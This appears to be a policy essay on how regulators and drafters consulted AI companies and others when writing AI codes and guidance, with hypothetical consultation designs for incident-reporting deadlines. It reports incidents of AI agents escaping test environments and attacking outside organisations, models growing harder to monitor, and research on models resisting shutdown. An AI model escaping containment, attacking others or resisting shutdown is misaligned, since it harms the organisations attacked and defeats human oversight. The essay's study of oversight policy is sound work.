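The AI Office began to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026, with powers to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. It sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be too late, because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

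One set covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and how companies monitor models already on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients, though Virkkunen reportedly confirmed they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

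Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, had found the AI Office very cooperative before the requests. He reads them as a sign that the Office now expects companies to have signed the code or complied with its three chapters in another way. This fits the Commission's earlier warning that non-signatories might get more questions. However, the companies in the larger group were chosen for missing summaries and missed talks, not for refusing to sign, so the requests don't show that the Office was punishing non-signatories.

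The AI Office can gather information through formal requests as well as consultation. During the drafting, a company could exaggerate the cost of a test without much fear of a penalty. A formal request to a model provider must include a warning of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and the AI Office can follow up by evaluating the model. It should therefore be able to get more reliable facts now than the chairs could in 2024, provided that it knows what to ask.

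In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act with little supervision) broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three organisations during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the response to these incidents as the first real test of the EU's AI rules.

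In early November the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission also wanted to know how the companies had changed their safety practices, and asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Drafters could not have got full answers to such questions in 2024 or 2025 because some of the facts did not yet exist. Consultation before a code is final can't replace continuing contact with companies, especially when the technology changes this quickly.

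The Act may not cover everything that happened. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about its reach. The Act has exemptions for research, and the agents escaped during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). They expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

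Both companies had signed the code, so the Commission can check what they did against the commitments they chose to make, which is easier than arguing from the Act's general wording alone. But the incidents show that the Commission can't judge how well a company controls its models from the fact that it signed.

Three campaign groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made a similar point in an open letter to EU leaders in late 2026. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them in asking for full enforcement of both the Act and the code. They argued that the most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to verify those declarations. The code was already final, so the letter couldn't change the text, but it could affect whether the Commission uses the code.

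The Commission also continues to consult the companies that signed the code. They have set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to apply it consistently. At the fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how analysing a model's use after release can help assess systemic risks, according to CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

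Meetings at which companies and officials discuss how to interpret the code can improve compliance, and companies may reveal practical problems that nobody noticed during drafting. But the meetings also give signatories a regular opportunity to influence what the code means in practice. A campaign group that fought over a sentence in a working group would have good reason to want the minutes.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, explains Commitment 8 of the code, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risks. It identifies four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and checking that the whole system works. Its recommendations and detailed checklist draw on legal analysis and practices from other safety-critical industries.

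The chairs could have asked experts from those industries for such a checklist in 2024. They may have lacked the time, or preferred to let companies organise themselves. General wording is also easier to agree on, since each company can assume it permits its existing arrangements. The report is useful for companies that want to comply, but it appeared 15 months after the code and shows how much detail the drafters left unsettled.

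### What the five indicators can settle

The timing is evidence that the consultation was for gathering information. The AI Office collected 430 submissions before the chairs had written anything, and the chairs asked for comments on every draft. The Act had already fixed the main duties, but the chairs still had to decide many details, such as which risks to list and when to require outside testing, so the responses could have changed the text.

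The choice of participants is more ambiguous. The open call could reach people the Commission didn't know. The provider workshops gave extra time to companies that had both technical knowledge and the power to refuse to sign the code, so they fit either gathering information or building support. An extra workshop for independent evaluators with no political influence would have been much stronger evidence that the drafters mainly wanted facts.

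We would learn more about the consultation's purpose from the questions asked in the private workshops than from the dates or the guest list. In the same hour, a good chair might ask "How long does this test take?" to get technical information and "Which measures would prevent you from signing?", which may be the start of a deal.

The responses to comments are also hard to use, because the chairs were not required, as American agencies are, to answer every significant comment. They presented their work at plenaries and published new drafts, which showed participants what had changed. But a participant could see that her proposal was missing from the next draft without learning whether the chairs found it wrong, illegal or unacceptable to companies.

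The chairs revised important rules several times, and even partly reversed themselves on fundamental rights, so the process was not purely for show. But it is unclear from the changes who caused them. Legal argument seems the most likely reason for the first change to the list of risks, and practical evidence may well explain part of the change to external assessment. The wish for signatures could have influenced both changes.

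Anyone using the indicators also can't assume that everyone in charge wanted the same thing. The 13 chairs were independent experts who may have cared mostly about whether the rules would work. The Commission had a deadline, a new law to defend and signatories to recruit. If their aims differed, the same workshop could have gathered information for a chair and built support for a Commission official.

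Dated notes from the provider workshops, published alongside the written comments, would help separate these motives. If, for example, an independent laboratory had warned in January 2025 that there were too few qualified evaluators, and the chairs had then checked its figures, the exception in the final text would look like a result of what they learned. It would look more like a concession if it first appeared after a private meeting in which companies said they might not sign, and nobody had checked how many evaluators there were.

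## Other consultations on AI codes and guidance

The code for general-purpose AI is one of several recent AI texts whose drafters sought outside input. The table shows how six others were developed.

| Text | How the drafters asked | Who took part | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US work on securing AI agents | Written questions, with no draft | More than 80 substantive comments | A summary of the replies |
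| US guidelines on the misuse of AI models | Written comments on two drafts | More than 70 experts, on the first draft | A second draft with two new appendices |
| UK code on the cyber security of AI | Written views on a draft code | 123 responses | A revised code and a guide to using it |
| EU guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI | Written comments on a draft | "Hundreds" of stakeholders | Final guidelines that cover fewer models |
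| EU code on labelling AI-generated content | Working groups led by six experts | More than 180 stakeholders | A final code |
| White House accord | Private talks | Executives and officials | One page, with six company signatures |

### Questions about AI agents

In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards institute NIST, asked the public how to make AI agents secure. In its Federal Register notice (2026), CAISI requested "concrete examples, best practices, case studies, and actionable recommendations" from people who have built and run agents. It said the replies might inform its tests and technical guidelines.

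In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Lam (2026) counted more than 80 substantive comments. One came from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The institute arranged its reply under CAISI's numbered topics, began with the questions CAISI had marked as most important, and cited published research, including work on AI models that resist shutdown.

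An official can check a published study fairly easily, but she could have found it without a consultation. She would learn more from a company's logs of an attack on its AI agents. Companies have good reason to keep such logs out of a public file, where competitors and attackers could read them.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026), which represents developers of the most advanced models, acknowledged that agents "remain challenging to evaluate" for safety and security weaknesses. The admission is somewhat believable because AI companies would usually prefer to say that their tests work. But a company could also use it to argue against strict testing rules.

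NIST published a report on the replies, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), within about three months of the deadline. Its abstract stresses what commenters agreed on. Most thought that agents create new security threats, that these threats discourage people from adopting agents, and that ordinary cyber security practices need adapting. They also wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help people share information and promote standards.

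Much of this is political information. CAISI now knows that guidance would be welcome, which helps it decide what to work on. It learns less about which defences work, since eighty people can agree that a threat is new without any of them having measured it. A later guideline that used an attack or a test result from one of the comments would be better evidence that CAISI had learned something technical.

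### Two drafts on misuse

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, had instead taken comments on a full draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). The draft set out voluntary guidelines for developers whose models could help somebody make a weapon or break into computer systems. Respondents included trade associations, campaigners and academic researchers. For example, Schuett, Williams and colleagues commented on behalf of a non-profit research centre in Oxford, in a response also titled *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

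The software industry association SIIA asked the institute to label a practice "aspirational" wherever it could not give technical guidance on how to carry it out. The label would improve the text where nobody yet knows how to measure a risk, because it would be accurate and companies would not have to pretend otherwise. It would weaken the text where a good test exists, because companies could use it as an excuse not to run the test. The institute could have found out which was the case by asking SIIA which practices it meant and then asking independent testers whether they could perform them.

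The second draft appeared in January 2025. According to the Federal Register notice, it included changes based on the comments and two new appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyber misuse. Werner later updated his article, *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024), to report that more than 70 experts had given feedback.

Groups with different aims were pleased with the result. The AI Alliance, an industry-backed group that promotes open AI development, said NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. In *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for stricter AI regulation, welcomed several changes that matched its earlier feedback, such as more detail on when developers should act during a model's life.

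The institute may have found improvements that suited both sides, which would be a good sign that it was learning. Or each group may have noticed only the changes it liked. Both also had a reason to claim credit, since members and donors want to hear that a submission made a difference. The appendices are better evidence of information-gathering, because they add detail that developers can use and don't obviously remove a burden from anyone. But the institute may have planned them before it read any comments.

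The institute had written the guidelines under an executive order from President Biden, which President Trump revoked five days after the second draft came out. The institute still took comments until 15 March, and Werner describes the guidelines as an active initiative in August 2025, seven months after the second draft. Support from the AI Alliance and the Center for AI Policy presumably helped the institute little once Trump had replaced Biden as its most powerful overseer.

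### The British code on cyber security

The British government already had a draft code when it began its 2024 call for views. It said it wanted to publish a voluntary code on the cyber security of AI and then turn it into a global technical standard. It asked only about security and left wider questions of AI safety to other officials.

The UK government received 123 responses to its consultation on the two-part plan. In a statement to Parliament, the minister called respondents "overwhelmingly supportive" of the plan. In its published response, the government said it was delighted by the scale of support and thanked people for technical feedback that had helped it update the code. The consultation apparently served both to gather information and to build support.

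The final code has 13 principles, one more than the draft. The extra principle covers how to dispose of data and models safely. This looks like a gap that someone with experience of retiring old systems would notice, and adding a duty is unlikely to please companies. The government also wrote a guide to help organisations, especially small and medium-sized ones, apply the code. The guide makes the code easier to follow without weakening it, though it should also make small companies more willing to adopt it.

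The level of support is harder to judge. The trade association techUK (2024) reported that most members who contributed to its reply saw no need for a new national code, although some agreed with the government's approach. If the government counted replies, it counted all of these members as one respondent.

Suppose 98 of the 123 responses (80%) supported the plan. If techUK's reply represented 30 companies that opposed it, and each had written separately instead, there would have been 152 responses and support would have been 64%. The government would have had the same facts about the industry but a much less impressive figure to give Parliament. A response document could avoid this problem by reporting how many members each association's reply represents and how many of them disagreed with it.

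### The EU guidelines for providers

In April 2025, while the chairs were still finishing the code for general-purpose AI, the AI Office asked for comments on planned guidelines about which companies and models the AI Act's duties cover (European Commission, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, 2025). Those duties apply whether or not a company signs the code. If the Commission thinks a model is general-purpose, its developer has to meet the duties or be ready to argue in court.

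The European Commission titled the consultation "targeted" but invited all interested stakeholders, including model providers, the companies that build on their models, civil society, academics and public authorities, to respond by 22 May. It has since described the consultation as public. The label matters because the Commission's rules on publishing a summary are stricter for public consultations than for targeted ones.

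The guidelines changed in at least one important way. Under the draft, a model that could generate text or images would normally count as general-purpose if its developer had used more than 10²² arithmetic operations to train it. The final guidelines of July 2025 raised this threshold tenfold, to 10²³.

As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 2 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training data takes about 6 × (2 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²), or 2.4 × 10²² operations. This model would have been above the draft's threshold but is well below the final one.

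Small developers gained from the change, whatever the reason for it. A respondent could have sent the AI Office a list of narrow models that the lower figure would have caught by mistake, which would be technical information that anyone could check. A start-up association could also have complained about paperwork until the AI Office gave way. Or the idea may not have come from respondents, since the Commission also used a pool of experts from its in-house scientific service, the Joint Research Centre.

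The European Commission gives the number of contributors only as "hundreds", which doesn't help to decide between these explanations. It had reported an earlier consultation far more fully. That one was about how to define an AI system and which uses of AI the Act prohibits. According to IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, a published report analysed the responses to each of 88 questions. Industry sent 47.2% of nearly 400 replies and ordinary citizens 5.74%, or roughly 190 and 23 replies. (IDPC calls industry's share a majority, though it is just under half.)

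A similar report on the provider guidelines could show whether support for the higher threshold came mainly from companies that would benefit from it. To show why the AI Office chose that threshold, the report would also need to give respondents' reasons and explain how officials assessed them.

### The EU labelling code

The Commission used working groups again for its code on marking and labelling AI-generated content. The code describes how to meet two requirements of the AI Act. People who publish deepfakes, or AI-generated text on matters of public interest, must label them, and providers of systems that generate such content must mark it so that software can detect it.

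Munch (2026) reports in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that six independent experts wrote the code on AI-generated content, and more than 180 stakeholders took part. The experts published a first draft in December 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), the final code came out on 10 June 2026, 53 days before the duties were due to apply, compared with 23 days for the general-purpose code.

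The process was also small enough for participants to get more attention. It had six experts for 180 participants, or about 30 participants per expert, compared with about 77 per chair for the general-purpose code, based on attendance at the opening plenary. With fewer participants, the experts may also have missed someone who knew something important.

Some of the evidence in this field is unusually easy to check. If a company claims that its invisible watermark survives editing, an expert can take 1,000 watermarked images, crop and compress them, and count how many a detector still recognises. A rival company or university could repeat the test. Claims about labels are harder to verify, because readers may notice a small icon in an experiment but ignore it when scrolling through the news.

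Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) predicts that the voluntary code will become an important reference point for showing compliance. If the law firm is right, many companies will follow the code because regulators and customers expect them to, so their behaviour will be weak evidence of whether consultation won their support. The public record has too little detail to show which participants changed the text or what evidence they used.

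### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check this monitoring, bring in an external auditor, and put a committee of independent board members in charge of the whole system. The accord is not legally enforceable, and Mascellino (2026) describes it as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

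In this case a regulated company drafted the pledge. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation between Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and sent a draft to other executives before they met Trump for lunch. Huang helped win their support.

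Two of the people who spoke to Politico said that Huang and administration officials had also helped to shape the text before the lunch (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). There is no sign of an open call for comments, or of any role for independent researchers, consumer groups or the firms that would carry out the audits. The dinner and the lunch were about a week apart, which left little time for an open call.

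The government had discussed a stricter plan with companies over the summer. Al Bayan's *كواليس مكالمة زوكربيرغ وترامب حول تنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic account of Politico's reporting, describes a proposal for an independent body that would test advanced models before release, modelled on the self-regulator that oversees American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and senior officials supported the idea, and the officials showed it to Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Zuckerberg told Trump in mid-August that he opposed it. David Sacks, a technology investor, had suggested a voluntary industry association instead.

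The accord is much closer to Sacks's suggestion. Zuckerberg's objection may have contributed to this, but Trump was already sceptical of regulation, and the White House said at the time that it was still considering every option. By showing the plan to companies, officials learned how strongly one of them would resist. They would have learned more about whether testing before release was practical if they had also asked people who test models for a living.

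The companies settled some of the details only after signing the accord in September. The accord had no timetable, as Stan points out. Signing was easy partly for that reason. On 3 December officials met the six signatories, and the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

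### Whether written requests bring better evidence

Someone whose reply is published may have to defend its figures years later, which is less likely with a remark in a meeting. But in a meeting an expert can ask how somebody arrived at a number and get an answer immediately.

These consultations don't show that written requests produce more checkable evidence. The Future of Life Institute sent CAISI references to published studies, while techUK's summary of its reply to the British government mostly reports what members thought. SIIA's summary consists largely of recommendations. All three organisations replied in writing, so the differences between their replies may have more to do with the questions they were asked. CAISI asked for case studies and concrete examples, and the British government asked for views on a plan.

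The EU's working groups are also a poor comparison, because the chairs of the general-purpose AI code received both written and spoken comments, and the published drafts don't show which were more useful.

A researcher could test this by taking a random sample of submissions from each process and counting how many contain data or a source that a reader can check. The samples would have to be fairly large. If 30 of 50 replies to a written request contained such evidence and 20 of 50 contributions to a working group did, the 20-percentage-point gap would have a margin of error of about 19 points. The researcher would also need notes of what people said in the working groups, which are much harder to get than written replies.

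### Whether companies keep to texts they helped to write

Meta's choices seem to support the idea that companies accept what they helped to write. It refused the EU code for general-purpose AI, then signed an accord that its chief executive had drafted. Microsoft and Amazon, however, signed the EU code early but did not sign the accord, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the lunch.

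However, the two texts differ in more than who wrote them. The accord is one page long and has no penalties, while the EU code is detailed and helps the Commission to enforce a law. A company that dislikes regulation would prefer the accord, whoever had drafted it. Meta could also attend the EU's workshops for providers, and it still refused to sign the code. If involvement made the difference, Meta cared about controlling the text rather than having a chance to comment on it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed both texts, though they led the drafting of neither.

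A signature is also only a promise, and the accord's signatories could all hire an auditor by the end of December but give it too little access to find anything. The American guidelines and the British code have no list of signatures, so a researcher would have to examine what companies do. The EU's guidelines for providers don't help either, because the Commission will apply its reading of the law whether or not companies like it.

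The labelling code may eventually provide a better test. It is relevant to thousands of publishers, broadcasters and advertisers, most of which had no part in writing it. Researchers could compare how well participants and similar non-participants label their content. Organisations that volunteered were probably keener on labelling from the start, so researchers would need to know how each one labelled its content before drafting began.

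## How each purpose would shape input gathering for frontier AI codes

The few companies that build the most advanced AI models hold most of the evidence about how those models fail, and the drafter of a code also wants their signatures. Banking regulators depend on banks for facts in much the same way, but banking law applies to banks whether or not they agree to it.

Much of the evidence is also dangerous to publish. For example, the Commission asked developers in August 2026 how they stop people, or an AI system, from stealing a model (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*), and publishing full answers would help someone steal one.

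The evidence also goes out of date quickly. The general-purpose code had been final for a year when AI agents escaped from tests in the summer of 2026. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* describes a special meeting that October on loss of control, how well people can monitor new models, and AI systems that improve themselves.

Suppose a drafter has to decide from scratch how soon a provider must report a serious incident. (Torchio and Goodger note that Measure 9.3 of the general-purpose code already sets such timelines.) She could design the consultation to find the right deadline or to win agreement on one.

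Both designs below are hypothetical. Many of the methods come from ACUS's *Appendix C*, a table of ways to engage the public that lists the strengths and weaknesses of each. The way they are combined here for an AI code is inferred from how consultation has worked elsewhere.

### A consultation to find the right deadline

A drafter who wants information to set an incident-reporting deadline should first work out which facts would change its length. With a short deadline, officials are warned sooner, but companies have to report events they don't yet understand. She therefore needs to know how long companies take to confirm an incident and how much harm an earlier report could prevent.

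She asks each developer for the dated records of its last ten suspected incidents, including false alarms. For each one, she wants to know when the event began, when somebody noticed it, and when the company was sure what it was. Suppose four companies send 40 cases between them, with these results:

| Time since somebody noticed | Cases the company had confirmed or ruled out | Cases still uncertain |
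|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 16 | 24 |
| 3 days | 28 | 12 |
| 7 days | 36 | 4 |
| 15 days | 40 | 0 |

Moving the deadline from one day to three would halve the number of uncertain reports. A seven-day deadline would remove eight more, but officials would wait another four days. That delay matters a great deal if an agent is still attacking other organisations, and much less if a model gave one user dangerous advice that the company has since blocked, so she might set different deadlines for different kinds of incident.

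She could also learn from the records that she is working on the wrong problem. If agents typically operated uncontrolled for two weeks before anyone noticed, choosing between one day and three would make little difference. She would do better to write a rule about monitoring.

Companies can't record incidents they never noticed, so she should also ask organisations that AI agents have attacked. Their records may show when an attack began. Security firms that respond to break-ins would know how long investigations take. Neither group can block the code, but that doesn't matter when the purpose is to gather information.

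Independent evaluators would be useful but not neutral, since they may have incidents of their own to play down. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, Virkkunen mentioned loss-of-control incidents at organisations that evaluate models, as well as at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, in her October speech to the scientific panel.

ACUS considers published requests for information useful when an agency "lacks knowledge and is open-minded about how to proceed". It also describes technical workshops, in which experts comment on an agency's data. It warns that participants may be biased and advises agencies to consider asking unaffiliated experts as well.

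For an AI code, the drafter would probably have to pay those experts, since checking system records can take weeks and a small laboratory can't do that work for free. The experts would also have to keep what they saw secret. The Commission might find such experts on its Scientific Panel. It appointed the panel's 60 independent members in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Members sign a declaration of confidentiality before they start work.

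The experts could pick eight of the 40 cases at random and compare the company's dates with the original system records. If ten of the 40 have wrong dates, this check has about a 92% chance of finding at least one. It can't reveal incidents the company left off the list, so the experts should also look through a sample of the company's internal security alerts.

The drafter can then publish the totals and explain her choice without revealing which company took 15 days. She should do all of this before she writes a draft, while she can still easily change her mind. If she sets the deadline using checked evidence, the consultation has worked, even if one of the companies later refuses to sign.

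### A consultation to win agreement on the deadline

Now suppose the drafter knows that anything from two to seven days would work, and her main worry is that companies or governments will reject the code. She should invite everyone whose opposition could hurt the code, and some people whose support would make it look fair. That means likely signatories, companies that build on their models, consumer groups and national governments.

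She should talk to governments early. For an EU code, member states help judge whether the text is adequate, and a ministry that first hears about a deadline through a company's complaint will be harder to persuade. Governments outside the EU may matter too. Torchio and Goodger report that representatives of the US administration tried to influence discussions on the general-purpose AI code.

She also needs a draft with a number in it, because people can't endorse a figure they haven't seen. Open meetings are useful at this point. ACUS says they let an agency explain its proposal, hear concerns, describe how it has responded to earlier input and tell people how else they can take part. After each meeting, she could publish a list of what people requested and what she did about it. The experiments on pilots' retirement suggest that this kind of effort may also improve the wider public's opinion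 of her, provided that people hear about it.

Much of the bargaining would be about wording. A deadline of "three days after the company becomes aware" sounds almost the same as "three days after the company confirms", but if confirmation takes 12 days, the second version gives the company 15 days from when it became aware. A company might accept a short deadline in exchange for a later start. Campaigners and the company could then both support the three-day deadline, even though officials would lose their early warning.

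Other concessions would harm the public less. The drafter could ask for a one-page notice after three days and a full explanation later. She could also state that an early report is not an admission of fault. Both concessions would make companies more willing to sign, and the second might also make them more willing to report.

She would probably discuss such terms in private. ACUS calls private meetings with particular stakeholders "shuttle diplomacy". It thinks these meetings give officials candid views, but warns that the meetings usually involve sophisticated participants and raise concerns about transparency and capture.

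A formal negotiating committee would be a poor fit because it is meant to represent all the affected interests. AI developers are few and easy to find, but a serious incident could harm a hospital, a website or a city's power supply, and no obvious organisation represents all the possible victims.

The table sets the two designs side by side.

| | To gather information | To build support |
|---|---|---|
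| Participants | Developers with incident records, organisations that agents have attacked, paid independent experts | Likely signatories, governments, companies that use the models, consumer and campaign groups |
| Questions | When did each incident begin, when did you notice, and when were you sure? | Could you accept three days, and what wording would you need? |
| Timing | Before the first draft, and again when the technology changes | Governments before the draft, everyone else from the draft until the final text |
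| Publication | Totals and reasons, with the records kept secret | Drafts, submissions and an answer to each main request |
| Test of success | Checked evidence changed the deadline or gave good reason to keep it | The most important developers sign and governments don't object |

### Where the designs collide

A drafter could try to run both designs at once, but several of their features conflict.

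One conflict is between secrecy and openness. A campaign group that hears "confidential records support seven days" may reasonably suspect that the companies chose the number. Torchio and Goodger report that experts in the general-purpose code's working groups complained of a distinct lack of transparency in the last months, from around the third draft. Even if the drafters had spent those months studying sensitive evidence, the participants could not have told this from a private deal.

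The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) offers a partial solution from another setting, cases where a company faces a possible fine under the AI Act. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts may read the unredacted evidence on the company's behalf, but may not show it to the company. The regulation does not suggest it, but a drafter could similarly let a technical expert chosen by consumer groups read the incident records. The groups would have to trust the expert's judgment of whether the published totals were fair, but that is easier than trusting the companies.

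Candour also weakens a participant's bargaining position. An engineer who says in the first week that her company usually confirms incidents within a day undermines its best argument for a longer deadline. The company will probably send a lobbyist to the next meeting in her place. Likewise, once the drafter admits that seven days would be acceptable, companies have little reason to agree to three.

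Consulting widely takes time because hundreds of participants need invitations, meetings and answers. The general-purpose code took more than nine months from its opening plenary to the final text. If developers introduce software in the meantime that confirms most incidents within an hour, a deadline based on records from the start of the process will be too generous. But a quick consultation of six well-informed organisations will miss people who could have pointed out a serious harm.

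The drafter could put the deadline in an annex and update it every six months from new records. This would keep the evidence current without reopening the whole code. But companies would have to sign without knowing what future deadlines they were accepting, and some would refuse.

### Separating evidence from bargaining

A drafter could run the two designs one after the other, with different staff. In the evidence stage, a technical team would collect and check the incident records, then publish the range of deadlines the records support, such as two to five days. In the bargaining stage, other officials would negotiate a deadline within that range with companies and governments. If the final deadline fell outside the range, the drafter would have to explain why in writing.

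This proposal is also an inference. ACUS associates requests for information with the early stages of rule-making and negotiation with a later stage, so an agency that followed its table would do something similar. But the table does not include advice to use separate staff or to settle the evidence before bargaining begins.

Torchio and Goodger come closest to asking for a new procedure. They point out that no EU legislation regulates how the Commission develops codes of practice, which leaves much to its discretion. They want official guidelines for greater transparency, fairer representation and better coordination. Such guidelines could include a separate evidence stage, though Torchio and Goodger don't propose one.

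The main benefit would be letting outsiders see what the bargaining had changed. If the evidence supports two to five days, a code that sets five may reflect a defensible concession to the companies, while one that sets ten clearly reflects a concession. Outsiders could not make this comparison for the general-purpose code's rules on external testing, because nobody published a finding on how many evaluators were available.

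Experts would also find it easier to take part, because they could answer a few factual questions and leave before the arguments about wording.

The Commission could base separate channels on two existing bodies, the Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum it appointed in June 2026. Both exist to support enforcement of the Act rather than to draft codes, so a drafter would need to adapt them. She would also need to check who joins the technical side, because when the Netherlands tried to separate expert advice from consent, people with direct interests still ended up on the expert bodies.

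### Why companies might still distort the evidence

Companies would know that bargaining came after the evidence stage. A company that wanted a long deadline could claim that incidents take ten days to confirm, so that the published range would include ten days. Separating the two stages might even make this problem worse, because the evidence would limit what companies could win later.

Some simple algebra shows when such a claim would pay. Let v be what one extra day is worth to the company, x the number of days by which it exaggerates, and s how far the final deadline moves for each day of exaggeration. The company gains v × s × x. If the drafter catches it with probability p and it then loses F, exaggerating is worthwhile only if:

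v × s × x > p × F

Suppose an extra day is worth €200,000 to a company, and each day of exaggeration moves the deadline by half a day. If the company exaggerates by four days, it gains two extra days, worth €400,000. If the drafter has a 10% chance of catching the exaggeration, the company must stand to lose at least €4 million to cancel the expected gain. If she has a 50% chance, €800,000 is enough.

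The drafter can reduce s by making the result depend less on any one company, for example by using the median answer instead of the average. Suppose five companies say they need 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 days. The average is 3.4 and the median is 3. If the slowest company claims 20 days instead of five, the average rises to 6.4, but the median is still 3. This protection fails if the companies coordinate. If they all add four days, the median also rises by four.

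She can raise p with random checks and with records from the organisations that agents attacked. She can also ask for records that predate the announcement of the consultation, because nobody wrote those to influence the deadline. Asking for these earlier records works best the first time, because companies will expect the request before the next revision and some may keep vaguer records.

Developers' interests also differ. A developer with excellent monitoring may want a deadline that its rivals will struggle to meet. Most developers want customers to think them competent, which discourages them from saying publicly that they need ten days to understand an accident. That pressure disappears if the claim is confidential. Companies are more willing to hand over records in confidence, but they can also exaggerate with less embarrassment, so confidential evidence needs more checking than public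 evidence.

A harder problem is that the AI Office both oversees codes and enforces the law. A consultation record that helps a drafter choose a deadline may also prove that a company reported an incident late. The drafter could promise that officials won't use these records to impose fines, which should make companies more candid. But the promise would look terrible if the records revealed a serious danger that a company had hidden. She would need an exception for that case, and companies would worry about how broad it was.

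Independent laboratories have a similar worry. Under the implementing regulation, people who voluntarily give the Commission documents for formal proceedings agree that it may let the accused company see them, subject to safeguards. A laboratory that depends on AI companies for work might hesitate to send evidence against one of them. The consultation would therefore need its own written rules on who could see submissions and what officials could do with them.

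Bargaining can also reveal facts that the evidence stage missed. A lawyer arguing over when a company "becomes aware" of an incident might mention that an outside contractor watches the company's alerts at night. The drafter would then have to decide whether the contractor's knowledge counts as the company's. She should consider the fact even though it arrived late. She could ask the technical team to check it and publish a short note on what they found. She could also set a final date for new evidence so that companies couldn't delay the code indefinitely.

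Separate consultation stages seem most useful for measures that depend on well-documented facts, such as how long an investigation takes. They would help less with definitions, where the facts are hard to separate from the wording. The Commission could test them by using them for half the measures in a code and the ordinary process for the rest, then having experts check how many of the factual claims behind each half were accurate.

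### Powers to demand information

A regulator that can order a company to hand over records doesn't have to win the company's cooperation first. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office could engage with providers only informally until it gained this power in August 2026.

*Article 91* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, lets the Commission ask a provider of a general-purpose model for the documents the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information the Commission needs to assess whether the provider complies. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a time limit. A provider's lawyers may answer, but the provider is still responsible if the answer is wrong.

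The first requests were titled "Simple request for information", which made them sound optional. Mondaq explains that under separate rules for AI systems, as opposed to models, companies don't have to answer a "simple" request, though they can be fined if they give a misleading answer. Under the stricter Article 91, the provider "shall supply" what the Commission requests. However, Euractiv reports that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request before the company risks a fine.

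According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

In the example above, the company gained €400,000 by exaggerating. If it expected a fine of €15 million, a 3% chance of detection would be enough to deter it. But actual fines may be much lower than the maximum, and the Commission has to show that the company was at least negligent.

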